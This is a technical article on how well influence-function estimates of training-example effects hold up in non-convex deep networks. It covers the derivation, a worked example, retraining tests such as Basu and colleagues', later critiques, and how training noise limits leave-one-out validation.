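# Validity of influence function estimates in non-convex deep networks

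## What an influence function computes and when it is accurate

An influence function estimates how a trained statistical model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly less. In machine learning, it is one of several methods of *training data attribution*, which score each training example by its contribution to some behaviour of a trained model. The behaviour is usually a single output, called the *query*. For example, a user might want to know which training examples made an image classifier label a dog as a fish, or made a language model complete a sentence with a falsehood.

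The most direct way to measure a training example's influence on a query is to remove the example, retrain the model, and measure how much its error on the query changes. Doing this for each example, one at a time, is called *leave-one-out retraining*, and it requires a training run for every example. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a classifier on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so scoring every image this way would have taken 55,000 more runs. To compare their estimates with retraining on a neural network, they cut the data to a tenth and the network to 2,616 parameters, because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. Leave-one-out retraining is infeasible for a large language model, where even one run is a major expense.

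Influence functions replace the retraining with a derivative. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how far estimates go wrong when some of the data are bad or the model's assumptions are slightly off. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the data's distribution and studied its first derivative. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, started from the more practical question of how far a regression's fitted coefficients move when an analyst deletes one observation. One of his examples was a regression of employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962. The residual for 1956 was the largest relative to its standard error, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients much further. Statisticians later tried to base such diagnostics on Hampel's influence curve, though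 Cook (1986) suspected that the curve hindered this work more than it helped.

These early applications used a few dozen observations at most. Koh and Liang brought the method into machine learning, and one of their case studies illustrates what a user can learn from it. They trained a model to predict hospital readmission from the records of 20,000 diabetic patients. They had deliberately left only four children under ten in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set. The cause wasn't obvious from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one of the misclassified children, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

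### The derivation

A model has parameters θ, a list of d numbers. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with those parameters fits an example z, and training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over N training examples:

C(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Any regularization penalty counts as part of the loss. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss in each parameter and points in the direction the loss rises fastest. The *Hessian* H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the training loss C. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, the surface around θ is bowl-shaped. A zero eigenvalue means a flat direction, and a negative one means the surface bends downwards.

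Koh and Liang derive the influence function by adding weight to an example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, take weight away instead, which flips every sign and fits the user's question better. Their downweighted objective is

Q(θ, ε) = C(θ) − ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0, Q is the ordinary training objective. At ε = 1/N, the term for z cancels, leaving the loss on the other N − 1 examples, up to a constant factor that does not change the minimizer. The *response function* r(ε) maps the removed weight ε to the parameters that minimize Q. So r(0) is the original optimum θ*, and r(1/N) is the result of leave-one-out retraining.

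That definition already makes the first assumption, that each downweighted objective has exactly one minimum, because otherwise r(ε) would not be a function. Bae and colleagues ensure there is only one minimum by assuming strong convexity, which means the objective is bowl-shaped and its curvature stays above some positive number everywhere.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇Q(r(ε), ε) = 0 for every small ε. Setting ε = 0 gives ∇C(θ*) = 0. This step uses the second assumption, that training has converged, so the trained parameters are at the minimum.

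This equation defines r(ε) only implicitly. The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which such an equation has a smooth solution, and a formula for the solution's slope. According to the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the theorem requires in this case that the gradient be continuously differentiable near θ* and that the Hessian at θ* be invertible. The Hessian must be invertible because the parameters can move along a flat direction without raising the loss, so the position of the minimum has no definite rate of change.

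Given both conditions, differentiate the equation with respect to ε:

[∇²C(r(ε)) − ε ∇²L(z, r(ε))] · dr/dε − ∇L(z, r(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket drops out and the first is just H. Solving for the slope gives

dr/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)  at ε = 0.

The influence of a training example z on the parameters measures how they change when z's weight in the training loss changes slightly. Reducing that weight moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on z, because z now counts for less in training. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move, which is farther in directions where the training loss curves gently than where it curves sharply.

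To get from an infinitesimal change of weight to an actual removal, follow the slope in a straight line as far as ε = 1/N:

r(1/N) ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The last assumption is that the change is small enough for the response function to be nearly linear between 0 and 1/N.

Finally, the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on a query q:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

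A positive value means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z was helpful, and a negative value means that z was harmful. The chain rule gives a linear approximation, so for the estimate to be accurate, the loss on the query must also be close to linear over the distance the parameters move.

The method is attractive because the product H⁻¹∇L(q, θ*) does not depend on z, so one can compute it once per query and then score each training example with a single dot product. But according to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting H takes on the order of Nd² + d³ operations. This is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters, so in practice researchers approximate the inverse.

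The Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of all the other training examples to the removal of one. Comparing gradients without it can mistake harmful examples for helpful ones. Koh and Liang showed this with logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and without the Hessian every training 7 appears helpful for a test 7 and every 1 appears harmful. With the Hessian, many of the training 7s turn out to be harmful. By the model's measure, these 7s are very different from the test image, and including them in training lowers the probability the model gives to that image being a 7.

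### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with one parameter. Let θ be an estimate of a mean, with loss ½(θ − t)² on an example with target t. The gradient is θ − t, the Hessian is 1 everywhere, and the optimum is the average of the targets. Suppose N = 100, the optimum is 3, and we remove an example whose target is 6.

Removing the example with target 6 lowers the sum of the targets from 300 to 294, so retraining on the remaining 99 examples gives 294/99 = 2.9697, a shift of −0.0303 from the original estimate of 3. The influence function estimate of this shift is the removed example's gradient at the optimum, 3 − 6 = −3, multiplied by the inverse Hessian, which is 1, and by 1/100, which gives −0.0300.

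The missing one per cent comes from the straight-line step. In this example one can solve for the response function exactly:

r(ε) = 3 − 3ε/(1 − ε).

The influence function keeps the slope at ε = 0, which is −3, but omits the 1 − ε in the denominator. That factor appears because removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature (the bracketed term that dropped out of the derivation at ε = 0). Omitting it makes a negligible difference when one example in a hundred is removed. If ten of the hundred examples had a target of 6 and all ten were removed, the true shift would be −0.333 and the predicted shift −0.300. With fifty such examples, the true shift would be −3 and the predicted shift −1.5.

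For a query with target 2, the loss at the optimum is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the training example with target 6 changes the loss by −0.0300. The true change is −0.0298. The example was mildly harmful for this query because it pulled the estimate away from 2.

The same denominator is missing from the influence estimate in linear regression, where Cook gave an exact formula for deleting an observation. The true change in the coefficients equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − v, where v is the observation's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the observation's own target determines its fitted value. In the example of the mean, every observation has leverage 1/100, which gives the ratio of 100/99 between −0.0303 and −0.0300. Leverage can be much larger than this. The leverages in a regression add up to the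 number of coefficients, so if there are half as many coefficients as observations, the average leverage is one half, and for an observation with that leverage the influence function predicts only half of the true change. This error occurs even though the loss is convex, the fit has converged and the Hessian is correct, because removing one observation is not a small change.

### Comparing estimates with retraining

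For models with more than a handful of parameters, researchers check influence estimates by removing a sample of training examples one at a time, retraining, and correlating the predicted changes with the actual ones. They report two correlations, both running from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of predicted against actual changes fits a straight line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of values, so it depends only on how the two lists order the examples. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) consider Spearman often the better choice because most people who use these methods want the influential examples in the right order of importance. Neither correlation is sensitive to scale. If every estimate were half the true change, as can happen in the regression above, both would still equal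 1.

When the assumptions hold, influence estimates agree very well with the actual effect of removing a training example. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, using a model with 7,840 parameters and a regularization penalty that makes its minimum unique. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed them one at a time, and retrained the model each time. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely. Bae and colleagues found the same for regularized logistic regression on two smaller datasets, Cancer and Diabetes.

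The smoothness of the loss also affects accuracy, even in a linear model. A support vector machine trains on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s increases with the model's confidence in the correct label. The hinge is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist, so it doesn't indicate how close an example is to the corner, where the example would start or stop contributing to the loss. Koh and Liang found that influence estimates for such a model considerably overstated the effect of removing a training example. When they kept the same trained weights but computed influence with a slightly rounded hinge, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining. This is relevant to neural networks because ReLU, a very common component of them, also has a corner.

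### What a deep network breaks

The assumption of a unique minimum is the one in the derivation that is most plainly false for a deep network. The training loss is not convex in the parameters, and a network with more parameters than training examples typically has many minima. Which minimum a training run reaches depends on its initial parameters. A weaker form of the derivation still holds. Barez and colleagues point out that θ* can be a local minimum, because the implicit function theorem still gives a unique curve of stationary points through it. But that curve describes only how this minimum shifts, and a network retrained from scratch may well reach a different one.

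The assumption that training has converged also fails, because engineers stop training early to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The gradient of the training loss is then not zero at the final parameters θˢ. Koh and Liang's small network had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000, each using the full training set, reduced its loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They argue that stopping early does limited harm as long as θˢ is near a minimum. Suppose one removes a training example z and then takes a single Newton step, which moves the parameters to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation to the loss. To a first approximation, this step is the sum of the influence estimate and a term from the leftover gradient that is the same whichever example one removes. The leftover gradient therefore shifts the predicted effect of removing each example by about the same amount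 and does not change how the examples rank.

The Hessian at θˢ can have negative or zero eigenvalues, and if any are zero, it has no inverse. Basu and colleagues found a Hessian with no inverse even in a network with one layer of five units, trained without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements.

The usual first fix is *damping*, which adds a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry of H and inverts H + λI instead. This raises each eigenvalue by λ. A direction with curvature 0.0001 has an inverse of 10,000, large enough to dominate the estimate, but λ = 0.001 reduces it to about 909. The inverse for a direction with curvature 1 barely changes. Basu and colleagues used λ = 0.001, and Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their network. Besides making the inversion more stable, damping changes which quantity the estimate approximates.

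Damping on its own works only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue, and in a large network that value is hard to find out. Many researchers therefore replace the Hessian as well. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to the parameters produces two terms, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and one from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The *Gauss-Newton Hessian* G keeps the first and discards the second:

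G = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Bᵢ Jᵢ.

Here Jᵢ is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The common losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are convex in the outputs, so Bᵢ has no negative eigenvalues. G has none either, because for any direction v the curvature vᵀGv is an average of the terms (Jᵢv)ᵀBᵢ(Jᵢv), which are never negative. G + λI is therefore invertible for any positive λ. In a linear model the outputs have no curvature in the parameters, so the discarded term is zero and G equals H. Replacing H with G therefore doesn't change the estimate in the cases where influence functions already worked.

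With both repairs the estimate for a deep network becomes

change in L(q) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q, θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

The remaining assumption is that the change is small, which neither repair was meant to ensure. Basu and colleagues are not sure it holds in deep networks, even though one example among many thousands carries little weight. The curvature of the loss can be very large in these networks, and a straight-line approximation is then inaccurate even over a short distance. The repaired formula returns a number for any network at any stage of training, but only experiments can show whether that number predicts the effect of retraining. In deep networks, many of the results have been poor.

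## Tests against retraining in deep networks

Koh and Liang tested their estimates on one neural network, a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits with 2,616 parameters. Convolutional networks scan an image with small learned filters. They picked a test image that the network misclassified and found the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then removed these images one at a time, each time training the network for another 30,000 steps. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, a good result given that the network had not converged and its Hessian needed damping.

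Each of these runs was a *warm start*, meaning that it began from the parameters the network had already reached. A *cold start* repeats the whole of training from the original random initialization. Strictly, leave-one-out retraining calls for a cold start, because its purpose is to show what the model would have been like if it had been trained without the example. A warm start takes much less compute, but it is also an easier test for the influence function, which only describes how the minimum near the trained parameters shifts. The test was also easier because the network used tanh, a smooth function, instead of ReLU, which has a corner, and because Koh and Liang compared estimates only for the most influential training images.

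Basu and colleagues investigated which other networks the result holds for. They also used warm-start retraining as the ground truth, and tested networks of increasing size, from one small enough to compute an exact Hessian to one trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs.

### Iris, with an exact Hessian

The Iris dataset has 150 flowers of three species, with four measurements for each. Basu and colleagues trained small networks on it for 60,000 steps, using all the training data at every step, and used the test flower with the highest loss as the query. They then removed influential training flowers one at a time and retrained for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters. They did this for the top 16.6% of the training set, which is at most 25 flowers.

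Basu and colleagues tested a network with one layer of five units. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The Hessian needed damping in the case without weight decay. They also compared how far the parameters moved in retraining with how far the influence function predicted, and the two distances disagreed much more without weight decay.

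Network size also affected the correlation, which fell steadily from 0.82 to 0.56 as Basu and colleagues widened a network from 8 units to 50. They describe the effect of depth as dramatic, with a considerable drop in correlation by eight layers. The predicted distances also became less accurate with depth, especially beyond five layers. They saw the same pattern with tanh and ReLU.

The set-up rules out two obvious explanations for these failures. Retraining started from the trained parameters, so the network did not end up in a different minimum because of a fresh initialization. Basu and colleagues also computed the Hessian exactly, so a crude approximation of its inverse did not cause the failures. When they switched to an approximate inverse, the correlations fell only slightly, though by more in deeper networks.

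Their own explanation is the high curvature of deep networks. In support, they found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose steadily with depth as the correlations fell. The mismatch in distances is direct evidence that the straight-line (first-order Taylor) approximation was poor, but the evidence that high curvature made it poor is weaker.

The influence estimate goes wrong when the curvature changes between the old minimum and the new one, either because removing the example takes some of the curvature away or because the loss is not quadratic. High curvature alone does not produce an error. In the one-parameter model of a mean, multiplying every loss by 1,000 also multiplies the Hessian and the gradients by 1,000, and the factor cancels in H⁻¹∇L. The influence estimate for removing the example with target 6 is still −0.0300, and the true shift is still −0.0303. The largest eigenvalue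 doesn't measure the change in curvature. The two may well rise together in deeper networks, but that needs a separate measurement.

In another experiment by Basu and colleagues, raising the weight decay factor from 0.03 to 0.075 in a deeper network substantially lowered the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. The fall in the largest eigenvalue may not explain all of this improvement, because weight decay also adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue of the Hessian and so increases the curvature in the flattest directions. These directions can dominate an influence estimate. Even with damping, the formula can predict a large parameter change along them, whereas gradient descent moves the parameters little along them in 7,500 steps. This difference could account for part of the mismatch in the network without weight decay, regardless of the largest eigenvalue.

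### Larger image classifiers

Basu and colleagues then returned to Koh and Liang's architecture and a tenth of MNIST, again retraining for 30,000 steps from the trained parameters, but this time with several high-loss test images. With weight decay, the Spearman correlation for the 100 most influential training images ranged from 0.92 for one test image to 0.38 for another. So the original result can be reproduced, but a user can't assume that it applies to the particular prediction they want to explain. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test image. Correlations also started to fall once the weight decay factor exceeded 0.01.

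They then repeated the comparison on 100 training images around the 30th percentile of influence scores, and the correlations dropped sharply, even with weight decay. They concluded that the estimates are precise only for the most influential examples. Some of this drop would occur even if the estimates were equally precise throughout, because scores near the 30th percentile are so close together that an error that would barely change the order of the top images is enough to scramble the order of these. The lower correlations may not matter to someone who only wants to find the top few examples, but they do matter to anyone who wants to rank a whole dataset.

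Basu and colleagues tested a range of architectures on full-sized MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. These included LeNet, an early convolutional network, here with 44,000 parameters, and the much deeper VGG and ResNet families. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and one with median loss, and removed each image's 40 most influential training images one at a time. The warm starts ran for 6% of the original training steps. These networks are too large for an exact Hessian, so the researchers estimated its inverse by sampling training examples.

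The Spearman correlations were as follows.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
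| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, only the smallest network gives good estimates for both test images. Two unrelated rankings of 40 training images will have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty. Six of the eight MNIST correlations for the VGG and ResNet networks with weight decay are below 0.31. But all eight are positive, which would be unlikely if the estimates carried no information.

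The CIFAR-10 correlations fit the explanation from Iris less well. They are mostly higher than the MNIST correlations for the same architecture, although CIFAR-10 is the harder dataset. Basu and colleagues suggest this is because the networks have less spare capacity on CIFAR-10. VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all had higher correlations without weight decay, so the advice to train with it does not carry over reliably. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the precise reasons for the variation between networks are hard to establish, and one correlation per cell is limited evidence.

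The agreement between influence estimates and retraining nearly disappeared on harder datasets. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the Pearson correlation was 0.15 and the Spearman correlation was 0.11 over several test images. For ImageNet, Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters and chose two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster. They removed each image's 50 most influential training images one at a time and retrained for two more passes through the data, about 5% of the original training time. Both correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

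Many of the training images with the highest scores looked sensible, even though the scores were almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining. The top 25 for the kit fox included a red wolf, a basenji and a dingo, along with an iguana and an African elephant. A user who checked the method by eye might well have accepted most of these images.

The retraining, however, may not have measured the effect of removal either. As a control, Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes without removing anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. They point out that changes of this size can obscure the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million. If further training shifted every run by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but the retrained losses varied a great deal. The ImageNet result therefore doesn't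 show whether the estimates or the measurement was bad.

Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead, since a group should have a larger effect, which is easier to measure. Their preliminary results with groups were no better. For a ResNet-18, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, depending on group size. Removing a larger group is also further from the infinitesimal change that the influence function describes.

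### Is the validation procedure at fault?

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) doubted the retraining tests more than the influence estimates. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attributed the disagreement to a lack of statistical rigour in the original study, which reported no significance tests.

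The criticism of the width result is reasonable. Each figure is based on at most 25 flowers, so a standard test does not clearly distinguish 0.82 from 0.56, although the steady decline across intermediate widths is some evidence of an effect. The gap between 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it is too large to attribute to the small sample. Epifano and colleagues also found that regularized networks gave more accurate estimates on Iris. Bae and colleagues later found no strong relationship between depth and the sources of the mismatch in a digit classifier.

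But Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer's parameters, and on Iris they retrained only that layer. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a logistic regression on the features they produce, and its loss is convex. Influence functions ought to work there whatever the network's width or depth. So the experiment doesn't show that width and depth are harmless when all the parameters can change, which is the case Basu and colleagues tested.

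The same caveat applies to their curvature results. In the text, they report that the largest eigenvalue rose with width and depth, as in the original experiment, but without a matching loss of accuracy (the caption to their plot instead reports no significant difference in the eigenvalue). This is only weak evidence against the curvature explanation, because their estimates did not depend on the curvature of the whole network.

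Their repeat also found the failure in larger networks. They trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten repetitions. Only the small network on MNIST produced a significant correlation, and the accuracy of the estimates fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

Epifano and colleagues blame the validation procedure for the low scores, starting with the Spearman correlation. They plot the estimates for two networks that both score about 0.85. On Iris the estimates follow the true changes closely apart from their scale, while on MNIST many are well off. This is a reasonable warning about the measure, but it doesn't support their explanation. If poor estimates can score 0.85, the Spearman correlation makes influence functions look more accurate than they are, so it can't be why so many scores were low.

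Epifano and colleagues' objection to warm starts is more serious. During retraining, the loss on the test example settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which they took as a sign that the network was leaving its minimum. If so, the "true" effect of removing an example depends on when the experimenter stops retraining. The resulting errors lower the correlation even when the influence estimates are good. They also matter more in larger datasets, where removing one example has a smaller effect. The weight removed, 1/N, is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000017 for MNIST. Basu and colleagues had defended warm starts by showing that they gave similar parameters and correlations to cold starts, but Epifano and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this for large datasets.

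This probably explains much of the failure on ImageNet, where the problem is directly visible in the control run. It is less likely to explain the failure of the Iris network without weight decay, which trained on all the data at every step and so had no randomly drawn batches to make the loss jump. Epifano and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish exactly where or why the procedure fails, but they conclude that the low correlations are not evidence against the accuracy of influence functions. That seems right for the largest networks, but an unreliable test is not evidence of accuracy either, so the estimates for those networks are still unvalidated. Separate experiments are needed to determine how much the randomness of training itself limits such tests.

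### Two meanings of "fragile"

Critics of influence functions also use "fragile" for a problem unrelated to retraining. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the trained model fixed and changed the test image. They call an interpretation fragile if an imperceptible change to the image can substantially change the explanation without changing the predicted label.

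Their model was a large image classifier that others had trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers, and it classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. To attack an explanation, they found the three training images with the highest influence scores for a test image and computed how each pixel of the test image affected those scores. They then changed every pixel's value by a small, fixed amount in the direction that lowered the scores. One step is enough because the part of the influence formula that contains the inverse Hessian and the training example does not depend on the test image.

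When an attack changed a picture by 8 units per pixel, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. The influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the model became even more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. Random noise changed the scores much less. At about 10 units per pixel, the rank correlation between the old and new scores still averaged 0.8.

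The scores may still have been correct. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that an interpretation method can be correct for both images, and that the explanations differ because the network itself responds so differently to them. They trained only the last layer, where the loss is convex and influence estimates should be close to the results of retraining. An estimate can therefore be accurate but easy to manipulate, which matters if an adversary might tamper with explanations. An estimate can also be stable under small changes to the query but fail to predict the results of retraining, which is the failure that Basu and colleagues describe. This second problem matters when deciding which data to remove.

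More recently, *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) calls attribution scores fragile when a small shift in the distribution of the training data could reorder them. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, worst-case bounds based on ordinary Euclidean distance between feature vectors were too loose to guarantee the order of any pair of scores. Bounds that measured distance relative to how much the features vary in the training data guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs. These guarantees cover only the stability of the scores, which can still predict the results of retraining poorly.

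## How randomness in training limits the retraining test

Leave-one-out retraining compares two trained networks, and the missing example is only one reason they might differ. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random batches, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. If the loss on a query rises after an experimenter removes an example and retrains, the cause could be the removal, the new starting point or the new batch order.

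Reusing the random seed fixes the initial weights and the batch order, but the hardware can still add variation. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel and doesn't always combine them in the same order, which changes the rounding. Training can amplify these tiny differences. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes repeated runs with everything else held constant. On an ordinary processor, the trained networks made identical predictions. On a GPU, their weights diverged within 100 steps, and the final predictions differed significantly.

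Morin and Willetts (2020) measured this effect for image classifiers in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs with the same seeds and 0.027 across runs with different seeds, so GPU randomness accounted for just over half of the variance. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that hardware effects were relatively small, but they compared these effects with the total error of attribution estimates, which can be much larger than the effect of one example.

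### How many runs one example needs

Suppose that removing an example raises the loss on a query by δ on average, and this loss varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10δ. The difference in loss between one run with the example and one without it then has a standard deviation of √2 × 10δ, or about 14δ. If the noise is normally distributed, the measured difference has the right sign only about 53% of the time.

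The average of n runs has a standard error of 10δ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 10δ√(2/n). Reducing the standard error of the difference to δ/2 requires √(2/n) = 1/20, so n = 800. Even with 800 runs that include the example and 800 that leave it out, the true effect is only two standard errors from zero. The 800 runs on the full data can be reused as the baseline for other examples, but each additional example requires 800 new runs without it.

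The noise also limits the correlation that any attribution method can reach with the measured effects. Suppose an experimenter trains one model on the full data and many others, each with a different example removed, and the true effects of removal have a standard deviation of δ across examples. The noise in the full-data run shifts every measured effect equally, so it doesn't change the correlation. But if each removal run adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 10δ, even perfect estimates would have an expected Pearson correlation of about 1/√101, or 0.10, with the measurements. Noise may have limited the correlation in Basu and colleagues' ImageNet test in this way, since its ground truth was noisy.

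Pairing the runs with and without the example by giving them the same seed cancels some of their noise. A correlation of 0.9 between their losses would reduce the 800 pairs to 80. A paired test in *LoRIF* (2026) still took 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, an early language model.

### How noisy the measurements are in practice

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, checked whether leave-one-out scores stay consistent when training changes. They trained one small convolutional network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST images, and another to distinguish the letters A and B, using about 800 images from CoMNIST, a similar dataset. They scored every training image for each of 200 test images, then changed one aspect of training, scored the images again and correlated the two sets of scores.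 They did the same for influence functions, computed with an exact inverse of the damped Hessian.

The average Spearman correlations were as follows.

| What changed | Leave-one-out, MNIST | Leave-one-out, CoMNIST | Influence functions, MNIST | Influence functions, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Order of the data | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.005 |
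| Batch size | 0.116 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A training image's leave-one-out score under one initialization is therefore almost useless for predicting its score under another. The most influential images were only slightly more consistent. The top tenths of the leave-one-out rankings from two initializations overlapped by 19% on MNIST and 12% on CoMNIST, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

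These figures imply a ceiling like the one calculated above. If two measurements of the same effect have independent noise, the correlation between them is the square of each one's correlation with the true effect. On MNIST, measurements from different initializations had a Pearson correlation of 0.043, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate at only about 0.2 with the effect measured by a single retraining.

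K and Søgaard then averaged the scores over 20 models and compared them with the averages over 20 others. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation for leave-one-out rose from 0.238 to 0.595, but the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.050 to 0.130. A few images probably had large, consistent effects, while the scores for the rest remained mostly noise. On CoMNIST, both correlations stayed near zero. Averaging did not make influence functions more consistent on either dataset, so noise in the ground truth can't explain the instability of the influence estimates.

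The tasks may have exaggerated the problem, because the networks were 95% to 100% accurate and removing one image in a thousand from such an easy task is unlikely to change much. K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out should not be a gold standard, and proposed planting training images that are expected to be influential instead. They added a small trigger to 100 training images of one class and relabelled them as the other class, so that these images should be the most influential for test images with the same trigger. Averaged influence function scores identified the planted images on MNIST but not on CoMNIST.

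In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether the effect of each training image on each test image was distinguishable from noise. Their approach is Bayesian in that they treat a trained network as a random draw from a distribution. They used 150 training and 900 test images of three MNIST digits, and 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. This gave 135,000 training-test pairs for MNIST and 250,000 for CIFAR-10. For each training image, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For every pair, they then computed a p-value, an estimate of how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

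With different initializations, the p-values averaged 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When only the batch order varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487, so initialization was the larger source of noise. For MNIST with varied batch order, the p-values given in the text are below 0.005, lower than in the table. The p-values also depended on the type of network. With varied batch order on MNIST, they averaged 0.025 for a two-layer convolutional network, 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer, even though Nguyen and colleagues trained slightly fewer parameters in the transformer than in the three-layer network.

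These p-values are more useful for comparing conditions than as literal probabilities. If no training image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the test is miscalibrated. It treats all 2,500 pairs of checkpoints, one trained with the image and one without, as independent measurements, which makes the p-values too small. It also doesn't account for the networks with and without the image starting from the same parameters, which makes the p-values too large.

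In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with effects well above the noise, and they recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs. They also found that none of the approximate methods they tested, including influence functions, produced average scores that correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. This is weak evidence against the methods, because no scores will correlate well with the measured averages if most of those averages are largely noise. Stable scores are also not necessarily accurate. On MNIST, the cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for leave-one-out, and Nguyen and colleagues regard the lower value as a sign of overconfidence.

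### Attribution as a change in a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes the randomness of training in the definition of influence. A dataset determines a distribution of trained models, and removing an example changes that distribution. The example's influence is some measure of the difference between the two distributions.

The simplest measure is the change in the average loss on the query. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) compares this to an average treatment effect, the quantity that a clinical trial estimates. Other measures also reflect changes in spread. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal shifted the average prediction modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Ranking examples by the average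 alone would have placed it below another example.

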